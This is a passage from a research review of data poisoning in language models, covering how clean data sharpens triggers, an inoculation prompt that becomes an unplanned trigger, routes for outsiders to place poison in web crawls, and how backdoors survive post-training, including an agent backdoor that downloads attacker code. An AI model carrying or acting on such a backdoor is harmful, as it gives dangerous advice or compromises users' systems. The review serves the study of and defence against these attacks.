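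A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never used German to answer ordinary questions. The team then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, it answered in German 72% of the time when a question contained the name, but never answered other questions in German.

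Longer training does not explain this. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps still produced 0% German answers, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell back to zero when all of them were. The height of that peak is uncertain because a second set of runs gave 37% for the same mixture.

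### Why contrast helps

Every poisoned prompt contains both the name and a request to continue a list of numbers. Those examples alone do not determine whether the name or the request goes with German. Clarke and colleagues describe this using ridge regression, a standard method that fits data while penalising large coefficients.

Each training reply gets a score for how much of the trait it carries, 1 if poisoned and 0 if clean. The regression predicts this score by adding two contributions, t for the task of continuing number lists and g for the trigger name. It predicts t + g for a poisoned example and t for a clean example of the same task. An ordinary question that mentions the name involves no number list, so the prediction is g alone, and the model will answer in German only if g is large.

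With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the expected fit minimises

n_p(1 − t − g)² + n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g².

The first two terms are prediction errors. The last two penalise departures from the original model, and c is much larger than a because the task shapes the whole prompt and reply, which gives the model a strong signal, while a name is a small part of the text. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the minimum is as follows.

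| Clean examples | Task, t | Trigger, g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, any t and g that add up to about 1 fit the examples, so the penalty determines the split. The penalty for relying on the task is 30 times smaller, so t gets nearly all the weight. Clean examples show the task without the trait, so adding them lowers t and shifts weight to g, the reliance on the name, even though the poisoned examples stay the same.

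If the clean examples only partly resemble the poisoned ones, the result becomes

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where q runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. With q = 0, clean data does nothing. With q = 1 and unlimited clean data, g still cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500. These are not percentages of German replies. The theory assumes only that such replies become more common as g rises.

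The formula may also explain why Souly and colleagues saw almost no effect of clean data. Once there is plenty of contrast, the last term is close to zero and adding more contrast changes little, as in the step from 10,000 to 100,000 in the table. Their German experiment always included hundreds of clean questions with English answers, and their harmful-request experiment had a refusal for every poisoned example. Neither of these fine-tuning experiments included a run on poison alone, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

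Some direct evidence for the explanation comes from Clarke and colleagues, who measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model's internal state towards the state that an explicit instruction to speak German produces. In a model trained only on poison, the shift was about 14% of the full distance for prompts with the trigger name and 7% for prompts with other names. In a model trained on the mixture, it was about 80% with the trigger name, and with other names the state moved almost entirely in other directions. These figures come from one model of each kind.

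The same effect is easier to see in a small image classifier. The team trained it on the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The network then classified 84% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 even without the patch, so it had mostly learned to link the label to the digits. After the team added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, the network relied on the patch instead. It now classified 60% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7, up from 10%, although no poisoned example had shown one of these digits.

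### Where the effect stops

If there are too few poisoned examples, adding clean data does not make the backdoor work. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones produced no German, 500 produced it on 18% of prompts containing the name, and 1,500 on 70%. The effect begins much more abruptly than the formula predicts. The minimum seems to depend on how often poisoned lists appear in a batch. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect nearly vanished once clean data had diluted them to well under one per batch. With 1,500, it persisted even at about one poisoned list in every two batches. The gibberish backdoor formed in pretraining with far sparser poison, but each poisoned document there showed the payload explicitly, while a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of it.

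For the poison to work, the clean data also has to resemble it. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German replies disappeared. Replacing half of them only weakened the effect.

Clean data is not always necessary. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller Google model, began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and the regression does not explain this result. Almost all the language-model runs trained LoRA adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, on models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Nobody has looked for the effect in pretraining or in the full fine-tuning of a large model.

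### Several backdoors in one model

A model can hold more than one backdoor. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a single copy of Qwen3-8B to switch to five languages, each with its own trigger name, using 3,000 poisoned lists per language and a shared set of 30,000 clean lists. In each of three runs, every name made the model switch only to the assigned language, though its Swahili was just repetitive text.

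That worked with names typical of each language. With five common American names, the model learned only German and French. Existing associations evidently made the task easier, so the result does not show that further backdoors take no extra effort. Still, finding one backdoor is no reason to think it is the only one.

### A trigger that nobody planted

The most worrying result involves no attacker. Developers sometimes have to train on data that contains behaviour they don't want, such as answers that exploit a flawed grading rule, known as reward hacking. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, where developers add to those examples an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. They hope the model will tie the behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. Dubiński and other colleagues had already found that a model trained this way can still misbehave when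 a prompt resembles the instruction.

Clarke and colleagues tested the effect of adding clean data. Their 970 training examples combined 194 low-stakes reward hacks under an inoculation instruction with 776 of the model's own normal answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. They then asked unrelated questions and had another model judge the replies. After training on reward hacks alone, 6.7% of replies under the inoculation instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. After training on the mixture, the share rose to 15.7%. In one such reply, the model told a user whose niece might have swallowed a button battery that there was no need to call anyone. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

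No training example contained advice like that, and no one had chosen a trigger, but the inoculation instruction had become one. A similar instruction that never appeared in training raised the rate to 9.5%, so a deployed model could encounter a trigger by chance. The effect is modest, and part of it comes from measuring each model at its worst point in training. Models trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% on the same measure.

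Clean data can also hide an otherwise obvious problem. In a further experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19–25% of its replies to a wide range of questions became misaligned. They then trained on 6,000 such examples, each with an unrelated, made-up deployment label, and added 30,000 general instructions without the label. When the prompt included the label, 39–44% of replies were misaligned, compared with at most 3.6% without it, which was no worse than the original model's rate.

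A developer could create these conditions just by merging datasets that use different templates. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the outputs of several specialised models might similarly learn a bad trait from one of them and show it only in that model's subject area. They propose removing or standardising labels that reveal the data's source before mixing datasets, but they have not tested this.

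## What does it take for an outsider to get poisoned text into training data?

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, an outsider can't add poison to the training set directly. The usual method is to publish text where a web crawler will find it and hope it passes the developer's filters.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Early poisoning research mostly assumed that an attacker could get poisoned text into training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two methods that depended little on luck.

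One method is to buy expired web domains. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who uses such a dataset downloads the images afresh. When a domain on the list expires, anybody can buy it and serve different images to later downloaders. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million images, or some 40,000 images. Researchers who studied ten datasets found that $1,000 could buy control of at least 0.01% of each, and 0.61% of the most exposed one. They then trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images from buyable domains. The model misclassified an image of their choice 60% of the time.

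Buying expired domains is less useful against language models. Common Crawl, the source of much pretraining data, stores the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner can change what future crawls collect but not what is already archived.

The other method is to edit Wikipedia, which is closer to what language models train on. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a predictable timetable. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot is taken stays in it even if an editor soon removes the edit from the site. Using only the logs of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. The median for other languages was 8.2%. The edits are free, but rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

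Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data. That small share offers little protection if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. English Wikipedia has roughly seven million articles, so 6.5% of them would be about 450,000. An attacker who managed a thousandth of that would still have placed about 450 documents, more than the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

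Since 2023, six of the image datasets have added a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes, and the most popular download tool can check it. Three datasets published after the warning still lacked hashes. Checking hashes also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting before releasing a snapshot so that editors have time to undo bad edits. They estimated that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

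### Comments on other people's pages

On the rest of the web, an attacker can't know which pages a developer will use, but can leave comments on a great many of them. Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability of such a comment by splitting it into three factors:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters),

where each factor after the first applies only to pages that got through the previous step.

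For the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of such pages with a poisoned question and answer. They then ran the program that strips out menus and layout to leave plain text, and 71.9% of the comments remained.

The last factor is the share of pages that passed the filters behind Olmo 3's data, which was 5.5%. Rules about features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a classifier trained to recognise good text kept 47.1% of what remained. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, so getting 250 comments into the data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages.

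The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones. The team also had a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page.

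### How far to trust the estimate

The 190,000 pages include the 96.6% that have nowhere to post a comment. An attacker would skip those and post only about 6,300 comments, so in this respect the 190,000 figure makes the attack look harder than it is.

In other respects it makes the attack look too easy. A page can have comment software that strangers can't use. In a separate count of 373,000 pages with comments, only 23% allowed posting without an account. Even where anyone can post, a spam filter or moderator may block the comment. To avoid harming real sites, the team posted only to its own test installations of WordPress, the most common platform, so nobody knows what share of these comments would appear on public pages.

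The filtering step is even less certain, because it depends on the developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a sample of raw Common Crawl pages through reproductions of three public filtering pipelines. The pipeline for the dataset C4 kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7%, and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.2%. These were ordinary pages, many not in English, so the rates for English pages with comments would differ, but they give a rough idea of how much the 5.5% could change.

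The comments were also much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment, averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents, and matching the amount of text would take about 8,400 comments. It is unclear whether an attacker needs to match it, because the experiments don't establish how much the amount of poison in each gradient step matters.

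| Assumption | Inclusion probability per page | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 250 comments included | 0.13% | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Only forms that need no account | 0.03% | 820,000 | 6,300 |
| Filters keep 15.3%, as with C4 | 0.37% | 67,000 | 2,300 |
| Filters keep 0.2%, as with DCLM-baseline | 0.005% | 5.1 million | 170,000 |
| As much text as 250 long documents | 0.13% | 6.2 million | 210,000 |

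Each row changes one assumption. Combining the bad ones would push the numbers higher still.

The calculation also takes its inclusion rate from one kind of poison and its poison count from another. The comments were fluent questions and answers in favour of one brand, while the 250 documents contained gibberish, which a moderator would probably delete. Nobody has shown that a fixed number of fluent examples is enough regardless of corpus size. The smallest share of poison in the team's training runs was 0.001% of all tokens. Reaching that share in a corpus of 6 trillion tokens would require 1.2 million comments to survive every stage.

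Commenting therefore looks workable for someone who can automate posting on a large scale, but the number of comments needed is uncertain by more than a factor of a hundred.

### Adverts and rewritten text

Advertising, another possible way to place text on other people's pages, failed as a route into training data. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. Nearly all the slots were empty placeholders, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. When the team opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared, but usually inside isolated frames that text extraction can't read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, all of it either automatic suggestions from Google or stray code.

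Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. The team tested this on pages with four kinds of poison that had already passed the filters. Random characters after a trigger survived in 1.2% of pages and word-for-word repetition of a question in 1.0%, but claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3%. With harmful answers, the content survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so most of the remaining harmful text had no trigger.

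Rewriting therefore tends to disrupt the kind of backdoor that 250 documents can plant, which depends on an exact string. But it protects a model only if the rewritten text replaces the original, and it is much less effective against poison that consists of ordinary claims.

### What has reached real crawls

Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, and found no attack. The closest case was a domain whose new owner served adverts.

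Zhang and colleagues have the best measurements for text. They tracked tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. A tarpit traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, while a data-poisoning service feeds it plausible text and code with deliberate errors. These tools are meant to waste resources or make models worse in general, not to plant backdoors, so their output is evidence only about whether outsiders can get text into training data.

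The team found eight websites that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such material. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a home-made tarpit and 14 from a service called Poison Fountain. It stored no generated text from the other five, mostly for mundane reasons, such as one site blocking AI crawlers and another displaying its text in a way the crawler couldn't capture.

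Archived pages can still be filtered out before they reach a training dataset. FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl, covers crawls up to June 2025. Of the three sites, only Nepenthes had pages in those crawls. The team searched two crawls that held 36 Nepenthes pages and found one of those pages in FineWeb. This agrees with their reproduction of FineWeb's filters, which kept 3% of the archived Nepenthes pages.

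If 3% of archived pages pass the filters, an attacker would need about 8,300 archived pages to get 250 into the training data. That is 17 times as many as Nepenthes got archived in six months. Nepenthes produces incoherent text, and Poison Fountain's more fluent prose passed the same filters 13% of the time. At that rate, 1,900 archived pages would be enough, but the archive held only 14 documents from Poison Fountain, ten of them code. For someone publishing on their own website, getting crawled often enough may be a bigger obstacle than the filters.

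Code filters stop very little of the poisoned code. A reproduction of the StarCoder2 pipeline let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. StarCoder2 takes its data from code repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to a repository. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on this material, and its effect on a model is unknown.

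Propaganda is a much larger example, but the evidence that it affects training is weaker. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at AI training data than at human readers. An audit of ten chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. This doesn't establish that the stories were in the training data, because a chatbot with web search can repeat an article it never trained on.

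News coverage can easily confuse poisoned training data with false text that an AI system retrieves from the web. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that tries to poison language models, and its example is a search engine's AI summary that falsely reported Donald Trump's death. A search summary draws on pages it has just retrieved, so the error isn't evidence that the model's training data was poisoned.

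### The DeepSeek claim

The best-known claim that an outsider poisoned a commercial model concerns R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The post *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reported that a single prompt made R1 abandon its restrictions. The prompt referred to Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Pliny had collected jailbreaks in a public GitHub repository. Because the prompt worked without web access, the post concluded that R1 must have trained on the repository. Banerjee and Aarne repeat this as an established case of a real-world attack, citing only the post.

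The post doesn't establish that much. Figueroa and Pliny inferred what was in the training data from the model's behaviour. They don't report searching the data or running a control, such as the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If the invented name had worked equally well, the repository would not have caused the result.

R1 was also very easy to jailbreak by other means. Cisco's researchers succeeded with every attempt, according to *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025). Cisco suspected that DeepSeek's training methods had weakened the model's safeguards, though the trade publication ITPro notes that there was no direct evidence for this either. A model with such weak safeguards might have complied with Pliny's prompt regardless of its training data.

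Around the same time, Pliny jailbroke Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with text placed online months earlier. According to Pliny, the model found the text through its search tool. Some observers called this data poisoning too, but a security researcher interviewed by The Stack classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows malicious instructions in something it reads while answering. Such an attack doesn't require any change to the model's weights.

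R1 quite plausibly trained on the repository, since public code is a standard source of training data. The claim that this caused the jailbreak is much weaker, so the incident shouldn't count as a confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor.

### Making it more expensive

The inclusion probability is a product, so a defence can work by making just one factor very small. For example, if text extraction discarded 99% of the comments that now get through, an attacker would have to post 630,000 comments instead of 6,300.

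Graf and colleagues propose that developers remove user comments before training, or filter them separately from the main text of the page. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls so that newly added user text can be treated as riskier. They haven't measured how well any of these would work. Removing comments also discards a lot of harmless conversation, and comparing copies can't help with a page the crawler hasn't visited before. None of the three proposals affects poison on the attacker's own website.

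Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating comments. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so safer settings there could close much of this route. Many owners now block AI crawlers altogether. Zhang and colleagues note that more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do so by July 2025. Where crawlers respect the block, it keeps comments out of the training data, along with everything else on those sites.

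Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep auditable records of what data they used and where it came from. These records let a developer find and remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad, though they don't keep poison out in the first place. This matters for a service like Poison Fountain, which generates new text for every request, so a search for known samples would miss the rest. The developers of TildeOpen filtered by source in advance, excluding the Pravda network's domains along with others under EU sanctions.

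Filtering by source requires knowing which sources are bad. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching the forums where people announce their poisoning sites, which is how they found the three in Common Crawl. But 88.5% of all the tool output they found in the archive, 4,353 distinct documents, came from two other sites that nobody had disclosed in the posts they collected. The developer of another tarpit ran both. Someone planting a backdoor would have more reason to keep quiet than these activists, who often publicise what they do.

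## Does a planted trigger survive the rest of training?

Even if poisoned data gets past the filters, the trigger it plants has to survive all later training, which an outsider can't control. Experiments since 2024 have found results ranging from almost complete survival to almost complete removal.

### The first results

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining data and then test the finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, then used supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean conversations. The poison in each model targeted one of four unwanted behaviours. Three relied on a trigger, which was meant to make the model either produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which could expose a company's confidential instructions)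 or answer harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and made the model favour one product over a rival, or a false claim over a true one.

After post-training, the gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Prompt repetition and the biased preferences also survived, in the weak sense that poisoned models measurably differed from clean ones. The backdoor for harmful answers did not survive. One likely reason is that safety training pairs harmful requests with safe answers, which directly contradicts this backdoor, while nothing in post-training deals with gibberish after a strange string. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have had too little pretraining to write a coherent harmful answer. With the trigger present, the replies were often incoherent.

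They also tried smaller amounts of the gibberish poison, and it still survived at 0.001% of the data. That is a million tokens, a little over twice as many as the later experiment's 250 documents contained. This remains the best evidence that a backdoor planted with so little poisoned data could reach a finished chatbot, but it covers only the simplest payload.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned backdoors directly into Claude models instead of poisoning their pretraining data, then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One backdoor made the model insert security holes into code. According to the summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them best, especially from smaller models. This shows that safety training can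 fail to remove a well-established backdoor. It is weaker evidence about poisoned web text, because an outsider couldn't supply the large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data used on these models.

### How quickly clean training wears a backdoor away

Souly and colleagues measured the decay of their German backdoor most directly near the end of Pythia's original training. They inserted five fully poisoned batches and then ran the last thousand or so clean batches. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, which means that most of the drop comes early and what remains of the backdoor can last a long time. For example, if the first ten steps lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points, a hundred steps would lower it by 20 and a thousand by 30.

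Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when given a similar but wrong trigger. These mistakes nearly disappeared during clean training, much faster than the backdoor did. A tester who tried something close to the trigger would therefore have been more likely to notice something odd before clean training than after it.

It's hard to predict how long a backdoor will last from how well it works at first. In another test, Souly and colleagues compared three ways of mixing in the poisoned data. All three gave an attack success rate close to 100% before clean training resumed. One of the backdoors then weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they draw no conclusion about which way of mixing makes a backdoor durable.

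Fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more. In the Llama runs with all the poison at the start, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack success rate to nearly zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples had come before. Far fewer examples were enough when they contradicted the payload. When GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor were trained to answer German questions in English, about 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples that contradicted the payload brought the rate close to zero.

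A developer who doesn't know the payload can't deliberately write those counter-examples. Ordinary post-training supplies them anyway for some payloads, as safety training does for harmful answers. It probably won't supply them for a command that appears only in an unusual situation.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested a more realistic sequence, in which a developer turns someone else's model into a software agent without knowing that it has a backdoor that makes it send out a file of login credentials. The team planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, and it worked on 100% of triggered prompts before the developer's training began. After 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning, it worked on 8% of them in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in a 30-billion-parameter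 model. After subsequent reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

Each of these rates comes from 100 prompts, each tried once, so one percentage point is one prompt. In a variant with the trigger placed as early as possible, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could easily be chance.

The backdoor survived reinforcement learning better than supervised training, which removed most of it. This may be because reinforcement learning is bad at removing backdoors, or because this run lasted only 150 steps. Some support for the first explanation comes from a result Zhan and colleagues point out, that Hubinger and colleagues' code backdoor also stayed active under reinforcement learning for safety. The trigger never came up in the reinforcement learning tasks, so the model never got a bad score for the payload. That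 doesn't by itself explain the difference, because the trigger was also absent from the supervised examples.

### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

In the most complete test so far, Hu and colleagues followed poison from pretraining to a working agent. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents, which answer a request by writing a command for the computer to run. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could change that program at any time without touching the model again.

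The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything once the model was in use. The test prompts contained only paths that were absent from the poisoned data, and the backdoor worked about as well on these as on the original paths.

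They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents were transcripts in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Others stated the rule in ordinary technical prose. For each combination, they trained three models from different random seeds, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens.

The table shows the share of about 1,000 prompts on which the finished agent produced the payload at least once in 32 tries, for each model size in parameters. The brackets show the lowest and highest shares among the three models.

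| Trigger and poison | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, rule stated | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| Ordinary text, demonstrated | 0.0% | 0.3% (0–0.9) | 3.2% (1.4–5.9) |
| Rare string, rule stated | 2.1% (0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| Rare string, demonstrated | 0.0% (0–0.1) | 0.0% | 0.0% (0–0.1) |

Clean models never produced the payload. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the team removed the rare string from the prompts, and they scored as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability.

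Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, because an agent in use may meet the trigger many times, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. On a single try, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload 50.9% of the time with the ordinary-text trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, 32 tries would succeed on about 44% of prompts, far more than the 10.5% observed. The successes must therefore be concentrated in a small group of prompts, where the backdoor works on about one try in six, while on most of the others it hardly ever works.

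Differences in the test prompts could also explain the large gap between the two triggers. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, for which downloading and running a program is a natural answer. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated tasks, and the team had deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The 92.7% is therefore the backdoor's success rate in a favourable situation. The published controls don't include the same setup requests with another company's path, so it's unclear how strictly the model keeps to the intended trigger on such requests.

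Clean fine-tuning seems to have brought the backdoor out, which is also unusual. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the payload on 0.4% of prompts after pretraining, 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that a model straight from pretraining hasn't yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the test can't show what the model has learned. With the ordinary-text trigger, though, one of the three largest models already produced the payload on 85% of prompts after pretraining, while the other two were below 5%. All three were above 80% after fine-tuning.

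The post-training used realistic methods on a small scale, with roughly 140,000 examples, about 9,400 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement learning tasks. The model went through those tasks ten times, with 16 attempts at each task per pass, for a total of about 32,000 attempts. Reflection AI reports more than 100 million for its Beam model. The pipeline also had no midtraining stage. It is an open question whether a backdoor that survived this much training would survive thousands of times more.

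### Why stating the rule worked better

Hu and colleagues think the agent learns a habit of replying in a certain way from transcripts, but something more like a fact from documents that state the rule. Post-training can easily overwrite the habit because it consists of many thousands of conversations that teach other ways of replying. Clean conversations show the agent how to write commands, but none of them contradicts what it has learned about the trigger, so the fact is still there when it chooses a command.

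Other work makes this plausible. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model applied such claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended them when another model argued against them. The training worked much less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. A rule about an obscure trigger doesn't contradict anything the model has already learned, so it should be among the easier things to teach.

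*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a similar effect without a trigger. Models whose pretraining data included favourable text about AI behaved better than the baseline models, and still did after both groups received the same fine-tuning on more than 2 million conversations and the same preference training.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues also studied how a statement turns into behaviour. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), they trained models on the source code of a set of functions, then on worked examples for only some of them. The models could then carry out other functions in the set, though less reliably than when the code was in the prompt. In one comparison, a single piece of code was about as useful as 100 worked examples. The models needed the later examples as well as the code, to learn how code relates to results.

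Similarly, the agents may have learned the rule in pretraining, then learned from the developer's own clean examples to turn what they had learned into commands. If so, the developer unknowingly completed the backdoor. That would also explain why the payload became common only after fine-tuning, though the unfamiliar chat format is a simpler explanation for at least part of the increase.

*Tell, don't show* (2023) found that statements can influence what a model does even when examples in the training data point the other way. But demonstrations don't always fail, since Zhang and colleagues' gibberish poison consisted of demonstrated conversations and survived almost perfectly. Neither kind of poison had much effect in most of the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the results whether post-training erased the demonstrated behaviour or the models had never learned it in a usable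 form.

The documents that stated the rule were also more varied, with 50 writing styles against 20 for the transcripts. Slocum and colleagues found that variety was a major reason their invented documents worked so well. Comparing equally varied documents and transcripts would show how much of the advantage comes from stating the rule.

### What the surviving backdoor cost

The main experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. That is 2,000 times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor needed, and about 240 times as much text. At the inclusion rate estimated for web comments, an outsider would have to post nearly 13 million comments to get that many into the data. If the attack's success depends on the poison's share of the data, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need 75 million poisoned documents.

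Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, always with documents that stated the rule. The table shows the results for finished agents. A prompt again counts if the payload appeared at least once in 32 tries. Each result comes from a single run, and a dash means there was no run.

| Model and training tokens | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
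| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Rare string | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Ordinary text | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Ordinary text | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Ordinary text | 0% | – | – |

The run with 2,500 documents in the largest model is the fairest comparison with the gibberish backdoor, because its documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the total in the 250 longer gibberish documents. The agent produced the payload in only about 22 of 32,000 attempts. The effect is probably real, because the agent never produced the payload on the same tasks without the trigger, but it is too rare to be of much use to an attacker.

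To separate the effect of post-training from that of the harder payload, someone would have to put a gibberish backdoor planted with 250 documents through the same post-training.

These experiments also don't settle whether the number of documents needed stays constant as models and their training data grow. In the main experiment, every model trained on the same amount of text. The smaller runs did give larger models more text, and with 50,000 documents the backdoors reached 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three sizes. But each condition was run only once, and chance affects the results too much for single runs to establish a trend. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that reached 20.8% had a stronger backdoor than all three models of that size in the main experiment, which reached between 0.3% and 9.4% with about ten times as much poison.

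### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, which would make the largest commercial models the most exposed. The models trained for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* seem to show the opposite.

Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another in five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the preferred brand than to the same answer with the brand names swapped. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised this rate by about 19 to 21 percentage points compared with a clean model, regardless of model size.

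After clean supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the original effect (40%) and the largest kept 2.6 points (14%). The second-largest model kept only 4%. With less poison (0.001%), the original effect was much smaller, but the pattern was similar. The smallest model kept about 60% of the effect and the largest about 20%.

| Work | What the team planted | Parameters | Trend with model size |
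|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Backdoors, by fine-tuning | Claude models | Larger models kept backdoors better |
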